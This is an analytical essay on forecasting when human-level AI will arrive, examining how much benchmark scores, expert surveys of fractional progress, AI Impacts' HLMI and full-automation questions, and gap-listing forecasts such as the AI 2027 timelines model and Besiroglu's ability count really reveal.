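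Bayes' theorem shows how much such training can matter. Suppose that someone gives a system a 20% chance of having a general ability to learn new rules, and is sure that a system with this ability would pass. If a system without it would pass only 5% of the time, then a pass raises the probability to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

or 83%. If training on similar puzzles lets half of the systems without the ability pass, the same result raises it only to 33%. The score hasn't changed, but it has become much weaker evidence.

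For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Banwait's system, which runs an open model on a single graphics processor, averaged about 60% on the public games in one pass but scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games. The gap doesn't measure overfitting alone, because the hidden games are harder and the two scores weight the levels differently. Still, it shows that public scores don't reliably predict private ones.

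Astra's scores come from private games, so they are much better evidence than scores from public games would be. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on many games of the same general type, and the foundation's privacy rules can't prevent that.

### From the part to the whole job

METR's study of software repair showed that a benchmark can measure a subtask accurately but poorly predict performance on the job that includes it. If maintainers reject half of the fixes that pass the tests, a system whose fixes pass for 80% of problem reports produces acceptable fixes for about 40% of them.

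Research is harder to assess because no automated test can check the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, but the agents could evidently do the engineering, which is the part of research most like existing benchmarks, without producing research that specialists would accept.

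Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens when people use AI for one part of a job. They found that it raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of making a release. If coding took up a share c of the time and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, the number of releases would be multiplied by

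1 / (1 − c + c / 2.8)

For a rise of 30%, c has to be about 36%. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. This is an illustration rather than the researchers' explanation, and people may also have used AI to write a lot of code that wasn't worth releasing. Either way, a forecaster who took the 180% as the gain in finished software would be far too optimistic.

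Other gaps between scores and useful work come from how a system reaches its answers. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that learned to recognise malignant skin lesions from photographs. It was highly accurate, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler. In another study, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse.

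The essay concludes that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world, but these examples show only that a high score can mislead, not how often it does. As scores rose in 2025, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew faster than forecasters expected, so customers presumably found the better models more useful. The studies of whole jobs fit a more modest conclusion, that usefulness has risen with scores but by less than the scores alone would suggest.

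### Joining old scores to new ones

Forecasters who want a long trend often have to continue it across two versions of a benchmark. They can do this safely only if they know how scores on the old version translate into scores on the new one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined this for METR's time horizons, which METR has measured with an original set of tasks and a revised one. Seven AI systems had results on both. Costa fitted the line

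log2(new) = α + β × log2(old)

If β is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and the growth rate stays the same. Costa estimated β at 1.206, so a model whose horizon is twice as long as another's on the old tasks would have one about 2.3 times as long on the new tasks (2^1.206 ≈ 2.3). For the same systems, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones. Anyone who plotted old results for the early years and new results for the later ones could mistake this change for faster progress.

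The evidence is thin because it comes from a single-author preprint covering only seven systems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true distortion could be negligible or almost twice the estimate. When Costa left out one system at a time, the estimate ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although they contain errors, and this usually makes the estimated slope too small.

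Costa's other comparison shows that the result can depend on the choice of scale. He compared the six systems that had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Using percentages, he found a slope of 1.312, which suggests that the new exam spread the systems further apart. When he converted the percentages to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.976, which suggests almost no change. Six systems are too few to settle which description is better.

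The obvious remedy is to run more systems on both versions. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take between 23 and 31 systems with a similar spread of scores. Even this might not work for ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI-2 is scored by puzzles solved and ARC-AGI-3 by moves in a game, so a fall from 84.6% on the first to 0.50% on the second can't be measured on a common scale.

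### What saturation settles

Once top scores are close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell which system is better or whether progress continues. But the scores show that AI can do tasks of that kind under the test's conditions. After Astra's result, for example, a forecaster should no longer count learning a simple game without instructions as an obstacle.

A solved benchmark can also be evidence against a theory about what AI lacks. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Someone who thought current methods learn too inefficiently for AGI should now be less confident, at least about games like these.

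But the result covers less than the foundation's definition of AGI. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only in moves, not in money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which many jobs don't. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a model can match people's efficiency without having formed the same abstractions or revised the same hypotheses. For a forecast, this matters mainly if the model's way of learning fails on tasks where the human way works. The foundation had said at the launch, before Astra's success, that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI.

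To find out whether a benchmark score predicts the ability it was built to measure, researchers would need to test that ability directly. They could take twenty systems with a wide range of scores, give each the same random sample of real jobs, and have experts judge the results without knowing which system produced them. If the higher-scoring systems also did better work, the score would be a useful predictor, and the researchers could estimate how much the work improves with each extra point. If experts would accept 90% of a system's work overall, its acceptance rate on a sample of 100 jobs would usually fall within about six percentage points of that figure.

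The jobs would have to be new to the systems and chosen by people who hadn't designed the benchmark, so that neither training nor the choice of jobs could explain the match. Researchers should also change details that don't affect the right answer, as Apple's researchers did with the kiwis, and check that the results stay about the same. If a system's benchmark score then rose from 60% to 95% while experts accepted no more of its work than before, developers would have solved the subtask, but the estimate of the work left before human-level AI should hardly change.

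## What do experts say when asked how far their field has come?

No benchmark covers a whole field, but a researcher who has worked in one for decades may have a sense of how much is left. The economist Robin Hanson turned that sense into a forecast. From 2012 on, he asked AI experts he met how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps up the same average speed, the whole distance takes T/f years, and the time left is

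T/f − T

If an expert says their field has come 5% of the way to human-level AI in twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years at that pace, with 380 still left. An answer of 10% would leave 180 years, and 20% would leave 80.

The result is very sensitive to mistakes about how much human-level ability requires. Suppose a researcher says her field has come 20% of the way in twenty years, and the field then finds that human-level ability requires twice as much as she had assumed. Those twenty years of work now make up only 10% of the total, and at the same pace the time left more than doubles, from 80 years to 180, because all of the extra work is still to be done.

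### Hanson's experts

Hanson first guessed that in the areas he knew best, those involving probability, AI had come 5–10% of the way in twenty years without noticeably speeding up, which left at least another century. Most of the experts gave similar answers. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on when advanced AI will arrive, lists 5% for reasoning by analogy, 10% for representing knowledge and less than 1% for robotic grasping in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from about fifteen such experts and gives a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392, the same date that follows from an answer of 5% in 2012.

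Two experts have said that constraint satisfaction, which deals with problems such as drawing up a timetable without clashes, is already beyond human level. Boi Faltings said in 2013 that it had passed that level twenty years earlier. Henry Kautz also put it beyond human level in 2016, but he estimated that work on language had covered only 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take another 180 years.

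The answers about language are old enough to check. Kautz's 10% in twenty years is half a percentage point a year, which would put the field at 15% by 2026. At the pace implied by Claire Cardie's 2013 answer of 20%, the field would reach human-level language in 2093. People disagree about how much of human language ability today's language models still lack, but hardly anyone would say 85%. Kautz and Cardie may have described the previous twenty years correctly, but the extrapolation failed because progress was much faster over the next ten.

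### Newcomers and veterans

The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) put Hanson's question to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them to compare the state of their area when they started, its state in 2016, and the point at which software would have roughly human-level ability at the area's tasks. The 107 usable answers imply a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure. When the survey asked directly for the date of human-level machines, the median answer was also 36 years from 2020.

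The implied time depended heavily on how long people had worked in their area. The eight veterans in the last row are also counted in the row above.

| Time in the area | Answers | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, so experience accounts for part of the difference between the two surveys.

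Progress may have sped up. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report that 67% of the researchers had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in the field, while 10% had seen faster progress in the first half. Suppose a field covers 12% of the distance in twenty years, with 3 points in the first fifteen years and 9 in the last five. A veteran who has seen all twenty years would report 12%, which implies another 147 years at the same average speed. A newcomer who arrived five years ago has seen 9 of the 97 points that remained then, which implies another 49 years. They agree about the field's history, but the newcomer's forecast is better if the recent speed lasts.

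Acceleration alone probably can't explain the whole gap, though. Counting from 2016, the newcomers' estimates put human-level AI 28 years away. The twenty-year veterans' estimates put it 146 years away, which corresponds to about 12% progress in twenty years. Even if all 12 points had come in the last five years, the remaining 88 would take 37 years at that rate of 2.4 points a year. To bring that down to 28 years, the typical newcomer would have to have started less than four years earlier and seen all the progress the field had ever made.

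Experienced researchers may also have a fuller view of the problem, because they have seen promising methods fail and their idea of human-level ability may include what those failures revealed. If so, they should also expect human-level machines to arrive later, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority didn't predict the dates people gave when asked directly. AI Impacts also considers whether newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

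The pattern may also arise because people answer "about an eighth" whatever the period. With f = 1/8, the time left is always seven times the time already spent, which is 28 years for someone who started four years ago, 91 for thirteen years ago and 140 for twenty. The forecasts for the three groups in the survey were 28, 90 and 146 years, counted from 2016. If people did answer this way, the forecasts reflect the length of their careers more than the state of their fields. Researchers could test this by asking the same veterans about the last five years and the last twenty.

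The samples differ too. Hanson asked people he met socially, some of whom worked on subjects, such as analogy, that machine-learning conferences hardly cover. Students also tend to join fields that are advancing quickly, so a survey of the busiest conferences will include many newcomers who report fast progress. With only eight veterans, a 93% confidence interval for their median runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest.

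AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If human-level AI needs every subfield, the date depends on the slowest one. One of Hanson's experts put progress on explanations that people can understand at less than 0.5%, which leaves almost 4,000 years. If a few subfields are enough, human-level AI could arrive much earlier than the median date.

AI Impacts also points out that some necessary subfields may not exist yet, so there is nobody to ask about them. Estimates within an existing subfield can also leave out necessary work, because the question covers only the tasks its researchers already study. A vision researcher in 2016 could have answered 90% for recognising objects in photographs without counting tasks her colleagues had not yet thought to try.

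Another result is hard to reconcile with any of these explanations. Researchers who named machine learning or deep learning as their area implied 32 years to human level, while those who named a narrower area, such as robotics, implied 44. If machine learning as a whole is at human level, its branches should be too, so it can't get there twelve years before a typical branch.

### Every task or every occupation

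The same thing happens on a larger scale when researchers give dates directly. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

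The table shows when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
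| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) can also do every occupation (full automation). HLMI therefore can't arrive before full automation or be more likely to arrive by any given year. Yet in 2016, the median researcher gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and full automation a 0.01% chance.

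Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to wording, but they describe HLMI as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person. A later date for full automation would make sense under that easier definition, which comes from an earlier survey, but not under the one AI Impacts used.

Some of the gap may come from the calculation. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Half of the researchers give their probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but in 2023 the 50% date for full automation was 93 years away. If someone's probability is still well below 50% at 50 years, their 50% date depends on how the fitted curve continues past their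 last answer.

The median answer in 2016 gave full automation a 3% chance within fifty years. If the yearly chance is constant, the total chance reaches 50% after more than 1,100 years. If the yearly chance starts near zero and rises, as it does for a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 3, the total reaches 50% after about 200 years. A respondent's other two answers help choose between such curves, but only if the respondent can tell a chance of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. The size of the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is therefore uncertain, but the gap is real, because researchers who named years directly in 2016, which required no curve, gave medians of 40 years for HLMI and 90 for full automation.

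Psychologists have a possible explanation. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. A description that lists its parts seems more likely than one that doesn't. In one of their studies, students on average put the chance that a death is due to natural causes at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73%. In the theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

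s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Listing the parts of A, which psychologists call unpacking, brings more evidence to mind and raises s(A).

In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found a similar effect on time estimates. People who first listed the parts of a job such as holiday shopping or formatting a document expected it to take longer than people who didn't, and the effect was larger for more complex jobs.

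AI Impacts' questions about full automation unpack the ways it could fail to happen. Researchers first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. They then reach the main question with several concrete examples of work machines may not be able to do. Suppose a researcher has equal support for "every occupation by 2060" and "not every occupation by 2060", and so gives the first a 50% chance. If the examples triple her support for the second, she gives the first 25%. In 2016 the median answer was 100 years for the occupation named as among the last and 90 years for all occupations. These answers are again incoherent, because all occupations can't be automated before one of them is, but they suggest that people stayed close to the hard case they had just thought of.

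Researchers in the 2023 survey also expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics but only 24 to reach HLMI, which covers every task. The difference between tasks and occupations can't explain this gap. The researchers may not have thought of the hardest tasks when they read a phrase like "every task". Or they may have thought that a machine could be a better mathematician than any human without solving the problems that no human has solved.

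Unpacking is less convincing as an explanation of the whole gap. In the study of causes of death, it roughly doubled the odds, from 1.4 to 2.7. Going from a 10% chance of full automation to 0.01% divides the odds by about 1,100. That figure may be too high, because people who write 0.01% may only mean "practically none", but it is still far larger than two.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they mention other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Some researchers may include physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task, or may picture companies actually replacing their staff despite the instructions. A survey could separate these explanations by splitting people into four groups and asking them about either HLMI or full automation,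 with or without the list of occupations first. If the list delayed both dates and the gap disappeared without it, unpacking would be the cause, but if the gap remained without the list, people would be reading the two definitions differently.

The later date may be more accurate, since people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take. But it may also be too late, because someone who goes through occupations one at a time may overlook that one method could automate many of them. The two dates can't both be right, and until somebody runs the experiment, a forecaster who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 is choosing without knowing which is more accurate.

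### How the dates moved as AI improved

Between 2016 and 2019, AI researchers came to expect some individual milestones much sooner, but not human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the forecast date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for human-level AI went from 2058 to 2060, even though the 2019 definition was easier, requiring machines to beat the median paid worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks. Forty-nine people from the 2016 survey also answered again under the original definition, and their date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group is too small to rule out chance. A forecaster who now expects the bestseller 25 years sooner, but human-level AI no sooner, must think more work lies between the two than she did before.

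Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Most of the milestones were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier, but the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third. Researchers had evidently come to think that less work would remain before HLMI once AI had reached the milestones.

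These shifts are smaller than some effects of the survey's design. In 2023, respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said in 17 years, while those who were asked for its probability by fixed years gave answers that implied 34. AI Impacts averages the two, so the trend between its surveys is more trustworthy than any single date. Each survey also draws different people. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74, so a change in who answers could look like a change in opinion. But AI Impacts found that recruiting from six conferences and journals in 2023, instead of two, had little effect on the forecasts.

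*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth survey, was published by AI Impacts in September 2026. Its date for HLMI was 2042, another five years earlier. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses and got answers from about 10%, and that it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The researchers answered in December 2024, before AI won Olympiad gold and before ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 existed, so the 2042 date does not reflect those results.

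A more recent panel gives a later date. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters answered in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, but only on the condition that it arrives before 2100. The median chance of that was 80%. Someone who held exactly these two views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of

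0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so her unconditional 50% date would be later than 2050. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Since this leaves out physical work, it should be easier to reach than HLMI, and yet the date is later. The panel includes economists, policy researchers and professional forecasters as well as AI scientists, so the difference may lie in who answered.

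On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the "first general AI system" moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 by July 2026. The expected wait stayed at roughly six years while AI's scores rose sharply. A forecaster with the exponential prior would also expect a constant wait. Another possible explanation is the definition, which requires a single system to answer exam questions, solve programming problems, pass a long Turing test and direct a robot to assemble a model car. Anyone who expects the robot task to be solved last has little reason to change the date when a model gets better at programming. The median for an easier Metaculus version without a robot is August 2028.

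Some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The sample is small and the definition is far less demanding than HLMI, so the poll doesn't show that experts have abandoned the later dates.

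In the same poll, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought that AGI was here or at most five years away, at least 18% must have given both answers. Unless they contradicted themselves, these researchers expect a breakthrough within a few years, so predicting an early date doesn't show that someone thinks present methods are enough.

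## How do forecasts that list the missing abilities work?

A forecaster can list the abilities they think AI still lacks, estimate how long developers will need for each, and add up the estimates. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario released by AI Futures in April 2025 in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic call their method "benchmarks and gaps". They first forecast when AI will reach top scores on a hard benchmark, and then how much longer it will take before AI can do real work.

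Their target is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many copies as it has engineers, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer. People may still decide which experiments to run, so this target requires much less than AGI.

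### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The benchmark is RE-Bench, whose tasks resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing programs that train models. People scored a median of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in April 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic count the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they think the best person could average. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reaches 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters used their own judgement in their simulation instead of this curve, and Lifland's 80% range for the saturation date ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, according to Epoch AI's comparison.

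An AI that saturates RE-Bench has only done tasks that take about eight hours, involve little existing code to understand, and have a program to score each attempt. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore wrote a series of harder milestones. Each milestone includes the previous one and adds a difficulty, so the estimates cover the work of combining abilities, which a list of separate skills would leave out.

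Each estimate is the number of months it would take to reach a milestone from the previous one at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates for the same list. The table gives the medians.

| Gap | What it adds | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people weeks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
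| Feedback loops | No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times the copies at thirty times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
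| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon estimate has the most data behind it. Lifland expects an AI that saturates RE-Bench to complete tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability, and he expects the first milestone to require completing tasks of about 90 hours. Reaching that length takes five doublings of the time horizon, or 15 months at three months per doubling, which is close to the 18 months in his simulation.

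The feedback estimate is mostly guesswork. Lifland guessed that taking away the scoring program and the chance to pick the best of several attempts would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects are even vaguer, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have made much of the progress needed. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine these ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months as roughly right. The geometric midpoint of that range is six months, but multiplying the geometric midpoints of his three ranges gives about four.

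Jurkovic had some data for the same gap. In METR's tests, the best AI's success rate on messy tasks that take people more than an hour was one that AI had already passed on tidier tasks seven months earlier. But his median estimate is only three months, partly because he expects that an AI able to manage very long projects will already have closed about half of the gap.

### Adding up the ranges

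For most gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic use a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. With Lifland's range for feedback loops, the median is six months but the mean is about 21 months.

Adding the medians of such lopsided ranges doesn't generally give the median of the total. Suppose that each of two gaps is equally likely to take 2, 6 or 18 months. Each has a median of 6 months, but if the gaps are independent, the median of their total is 20 months instead of 12. If both gaps always take the same time, the total is 4, 12 or 36 months. The median is then 12, but the chance of 36 months rises from one in nine to one in three. The forecasters assume a correlation of 0.7, between these two cases, because the same advance might help with several gaps. A computer then draws a value for every gap, adds the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

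The simulation also converts months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar time. If AI saturated RE-Bench at the end of 2026, Lifland's 42.5 months would end in mid-2030. His original median was earlier, December 2028, largely because the model assumes AI tools will speed up research along the way. His 80% range ran from December 2025 to after 2050. When he also considered influences outside the model, such as geopolitics, his median was 2030.

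### The gaps that nobody listed

A critic of the scenario objected that such lists have a poor record, because people are bad at judging which abilities a job needs and find more gaps once AI has closed the original ones. One of the scenario's authors replied that it was generally clearer with earlier benchmarks that an AI could solve them and still be far from AGI or superhuman coding. But he agreed that forecasters should learn from cases like chess, which people once considered sufficient.

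A better defence is that Lifland and Jurkovic don't claim that RE-Bench is sufficient. They expect it to fall short and list the reasons. METR later found that maintainers reject about half of the fixes that pass their tests. This fits the list quite well, since the feedback gap is about doing good work without tests to aim at. Lifland and Jurkovic claim that the listed gaps, plus an allowance for others, cover what RE-Bench misses, so the objection is then about whether that allowance is too small.

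Lifland's six named gaps add up to 37 months, and his allowance for the rest is 5.5. Suppose that every ten months of work on gaps reveals a further 1.3 months of work, which in turn reveals more at the same rate. The total is then

37 / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 42.5

which is his figure. If every ten months of work reveals five more, the total is 74 months, and if it reveals ten, the work never ends. Douglas Lenat's estimate for Cyc, which turned out to be about a hundred times too low, would need a rate of 9.9. Nobody has measured this rate for coding, but a forecaster who expects it to be anywhere near the rates in the famous failures should find 5.5 months far too short.

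The critic also asked why the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. The reply was that a superhuman coder hardly needs it. This is reasonable because people would still choose the experiments, but a list for an automated researcher would have to include it.

### Where FutureSearch disagreed

FutureSearch's total is about 32 months longer than Lifland's, even though its estimate for time horizons is five months shorter. Feedback loops account for the largest difference, about 12 months, followed by unlisted gaps (nine months) and large codebases (eight months). The list lets the two groups see which estimates they disagree on. Without it, they could only have argued about whether 2030 was too early or 2033 too late.

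Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch says his team reasoned that if a project takes people six months, researchers may need about as long to produce training examples or check an AI's results, so they can hardly build an AI for such projects much faster. He also considers a large change to a huge codebase a different kind of problem from a small change, and doubts that the trend for small changes will hold for large ones. His team expects the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI had measured a fiftyfold fall.

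Schwarz's main candidate for an unforeseen difficulty is communication between AI agents. Even for a narrow job such as speeding up one piece of code, a team has to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for unlisted gaps, but part of that time is for communication, a difficulty it could already name. If communication had its own row in the table, the last row would only have to cover difficulties nobody had thought of yet.

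### What the critics changed

In May 2025, after comments by Peter Johnson, Lifland moved his median forecast from December 2028 to March 2030. More than half of the delay came from a new assumption that research effort has diminishing returns. None of the changes he listed lengthened a gap or added a new one.

In June, a critic who writes as titotal attacked the forecast at length. The forecasters answered in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They rejected most of the criticism but admitted to a bug in the code that makes research speed up over time. In their example, research starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and reaches 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Halfway through, the speed should have been

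1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.87

but the code made it 3.06. This brought the median forward by about nine months, more than Lifland had allowed for all the unlisted gaps together. The forecasters also accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary, since they could have started from current time horizons instead.

Titotal also objected more broadly that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The forecasters replied that everyone has to rely on some guess about AI, even if only when deciding whether to go to law school, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. That may be right, but the model shouldn't make anyone much more confident than the intuitions behind it would. Nobody can yet test most of the gap estimates either, because the necessary benchmarks don't exist. Sarma and colleagues find the same weakness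 across the field, where few forecasts are old enough to check and influential models have had little independent testing.

AI Futures Project has since replaced the method. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models did, largely because it assumes a smaller speed-up from AI before then. So the known revisions have mostly concerned speed. They don't show that the list of gaps was complete, since nobody has reached the end of it yet.

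### Counting major abilities

A much shorter list can give a later date. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel asked Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025 why they expected AI to take so long. Both had worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They were forecasting an AI that can do everything a remote worker does. Erdil expected it around 2045, and Besiroglu about five years earlier.

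Besiroglu counted the major abilities AI had gained over roughly ten years, during which the computing power (compute) that developers used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. AI learned to play complex games, then to use language, and then to reason abstractly, which he grouped with coding and mathematics. That is about one major ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute. He suggested remote work might also need coherence over very long tasks, independent action, and a full understanding of images and sound. But he thought developers could increase compute by only three or four more orders of magnitude before compute took up a sizeable share of the world's output.

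The table shows what his rates imply if one, three or six abilities are missing. The last column assumes compute grows tenfold a year for another three and a half years and then tenfold every three years.

| Missing abilities | Orders of magnitude needed | Date at the old pace | Date if compute slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 3 | 9 | 2034 | 2045 |
| 6 | 18 | 2043 | 2072 |

The three or four orders of magnitude of growth that Besiroglu thought were left are enough for only one missing ability. If three are missing, developers run out of fast growth about a third of the way through. The slower rate in the last column is an illustration that neither he nor Erdil proposed, but it shows how a list of only three missing abilities can lead to a forecast of 2045.

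What counts as one ability is arbitrary. If Besiroglu had counted reasoning, coding and mathematics separately, AI would have gained five abilities at about two orders of magnitude of compute each. But to be consistent, he would also have had to divide the missing abilities more finely, and the total would have stayed about the same. The estimate therefore depends on the ratio of missing abilities to solved ones. Three of each means that AI was halfway in 2025. This answers Hanson's question with compute in place of years, and it is just as sensitive to anything the expert leaves out.

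### Was reasoning cheap?

Patel objected that the most recent abilities had needed very little extra compute. Developers had turned a language model into a competent chatbot with about 1% more, and reasoning had also taken only a small fraction of the total. An increase of 1% is 0.004 orders of magnitude, far less than three. He asked why working independently on a computer shouldn't also need little compute, given that reasoning had looked hard but needed little.

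Besiroglu replied that building a reasoning model looks easy only in hindsight. A team that tried it in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of graphics processors, trillions of words of training data, and ways to make the model run fast enough to be useful. He expected that whatever finally makes AI act independently will look simple too, once years of work have gone into everything it depends on.

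Both points can be true. The last step took little compute because developers had already completed the steps before it, so an average of three orders of magnitude per ability is a poor guide to how much compute the next one will take. That depends on whether today's models already provide most of what the next ability needs. Patel thought they might, since nobody in 2015 had anything comparable to build on. Erdil answered that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, had also looked like such a foundation, but people who tried to apply it to mathematics got poor results.

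He also pointed to Anthropic's Claude playing the game Pokémon Red. Claude could probably have told a stuck player how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but when it played the game itself, it was stuck there for 48 hours. Patel thought Claude only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy. A list of missing abilities can't show how hard that is, because "uses what it knows" would take up one line whether it was a small repair or a major ability.

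By December 2025, Patel thought the main missing ability was human-level learning on the job. By Besiroglu's count, the remaining compute would be just about enough to develop one ability of that size.

Besiroglu said he would revise his view substantially if an AI could download an arbitrary new game, released too late to appear in its training data, and play it to the end. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is a step in that direction, because those games were also new to it. But they are small puzzles on a grid, while a commercial game can take dozens of hours and requires a player to follow a story, moving images and sound. The score doesn't show that Astra would pass his test.

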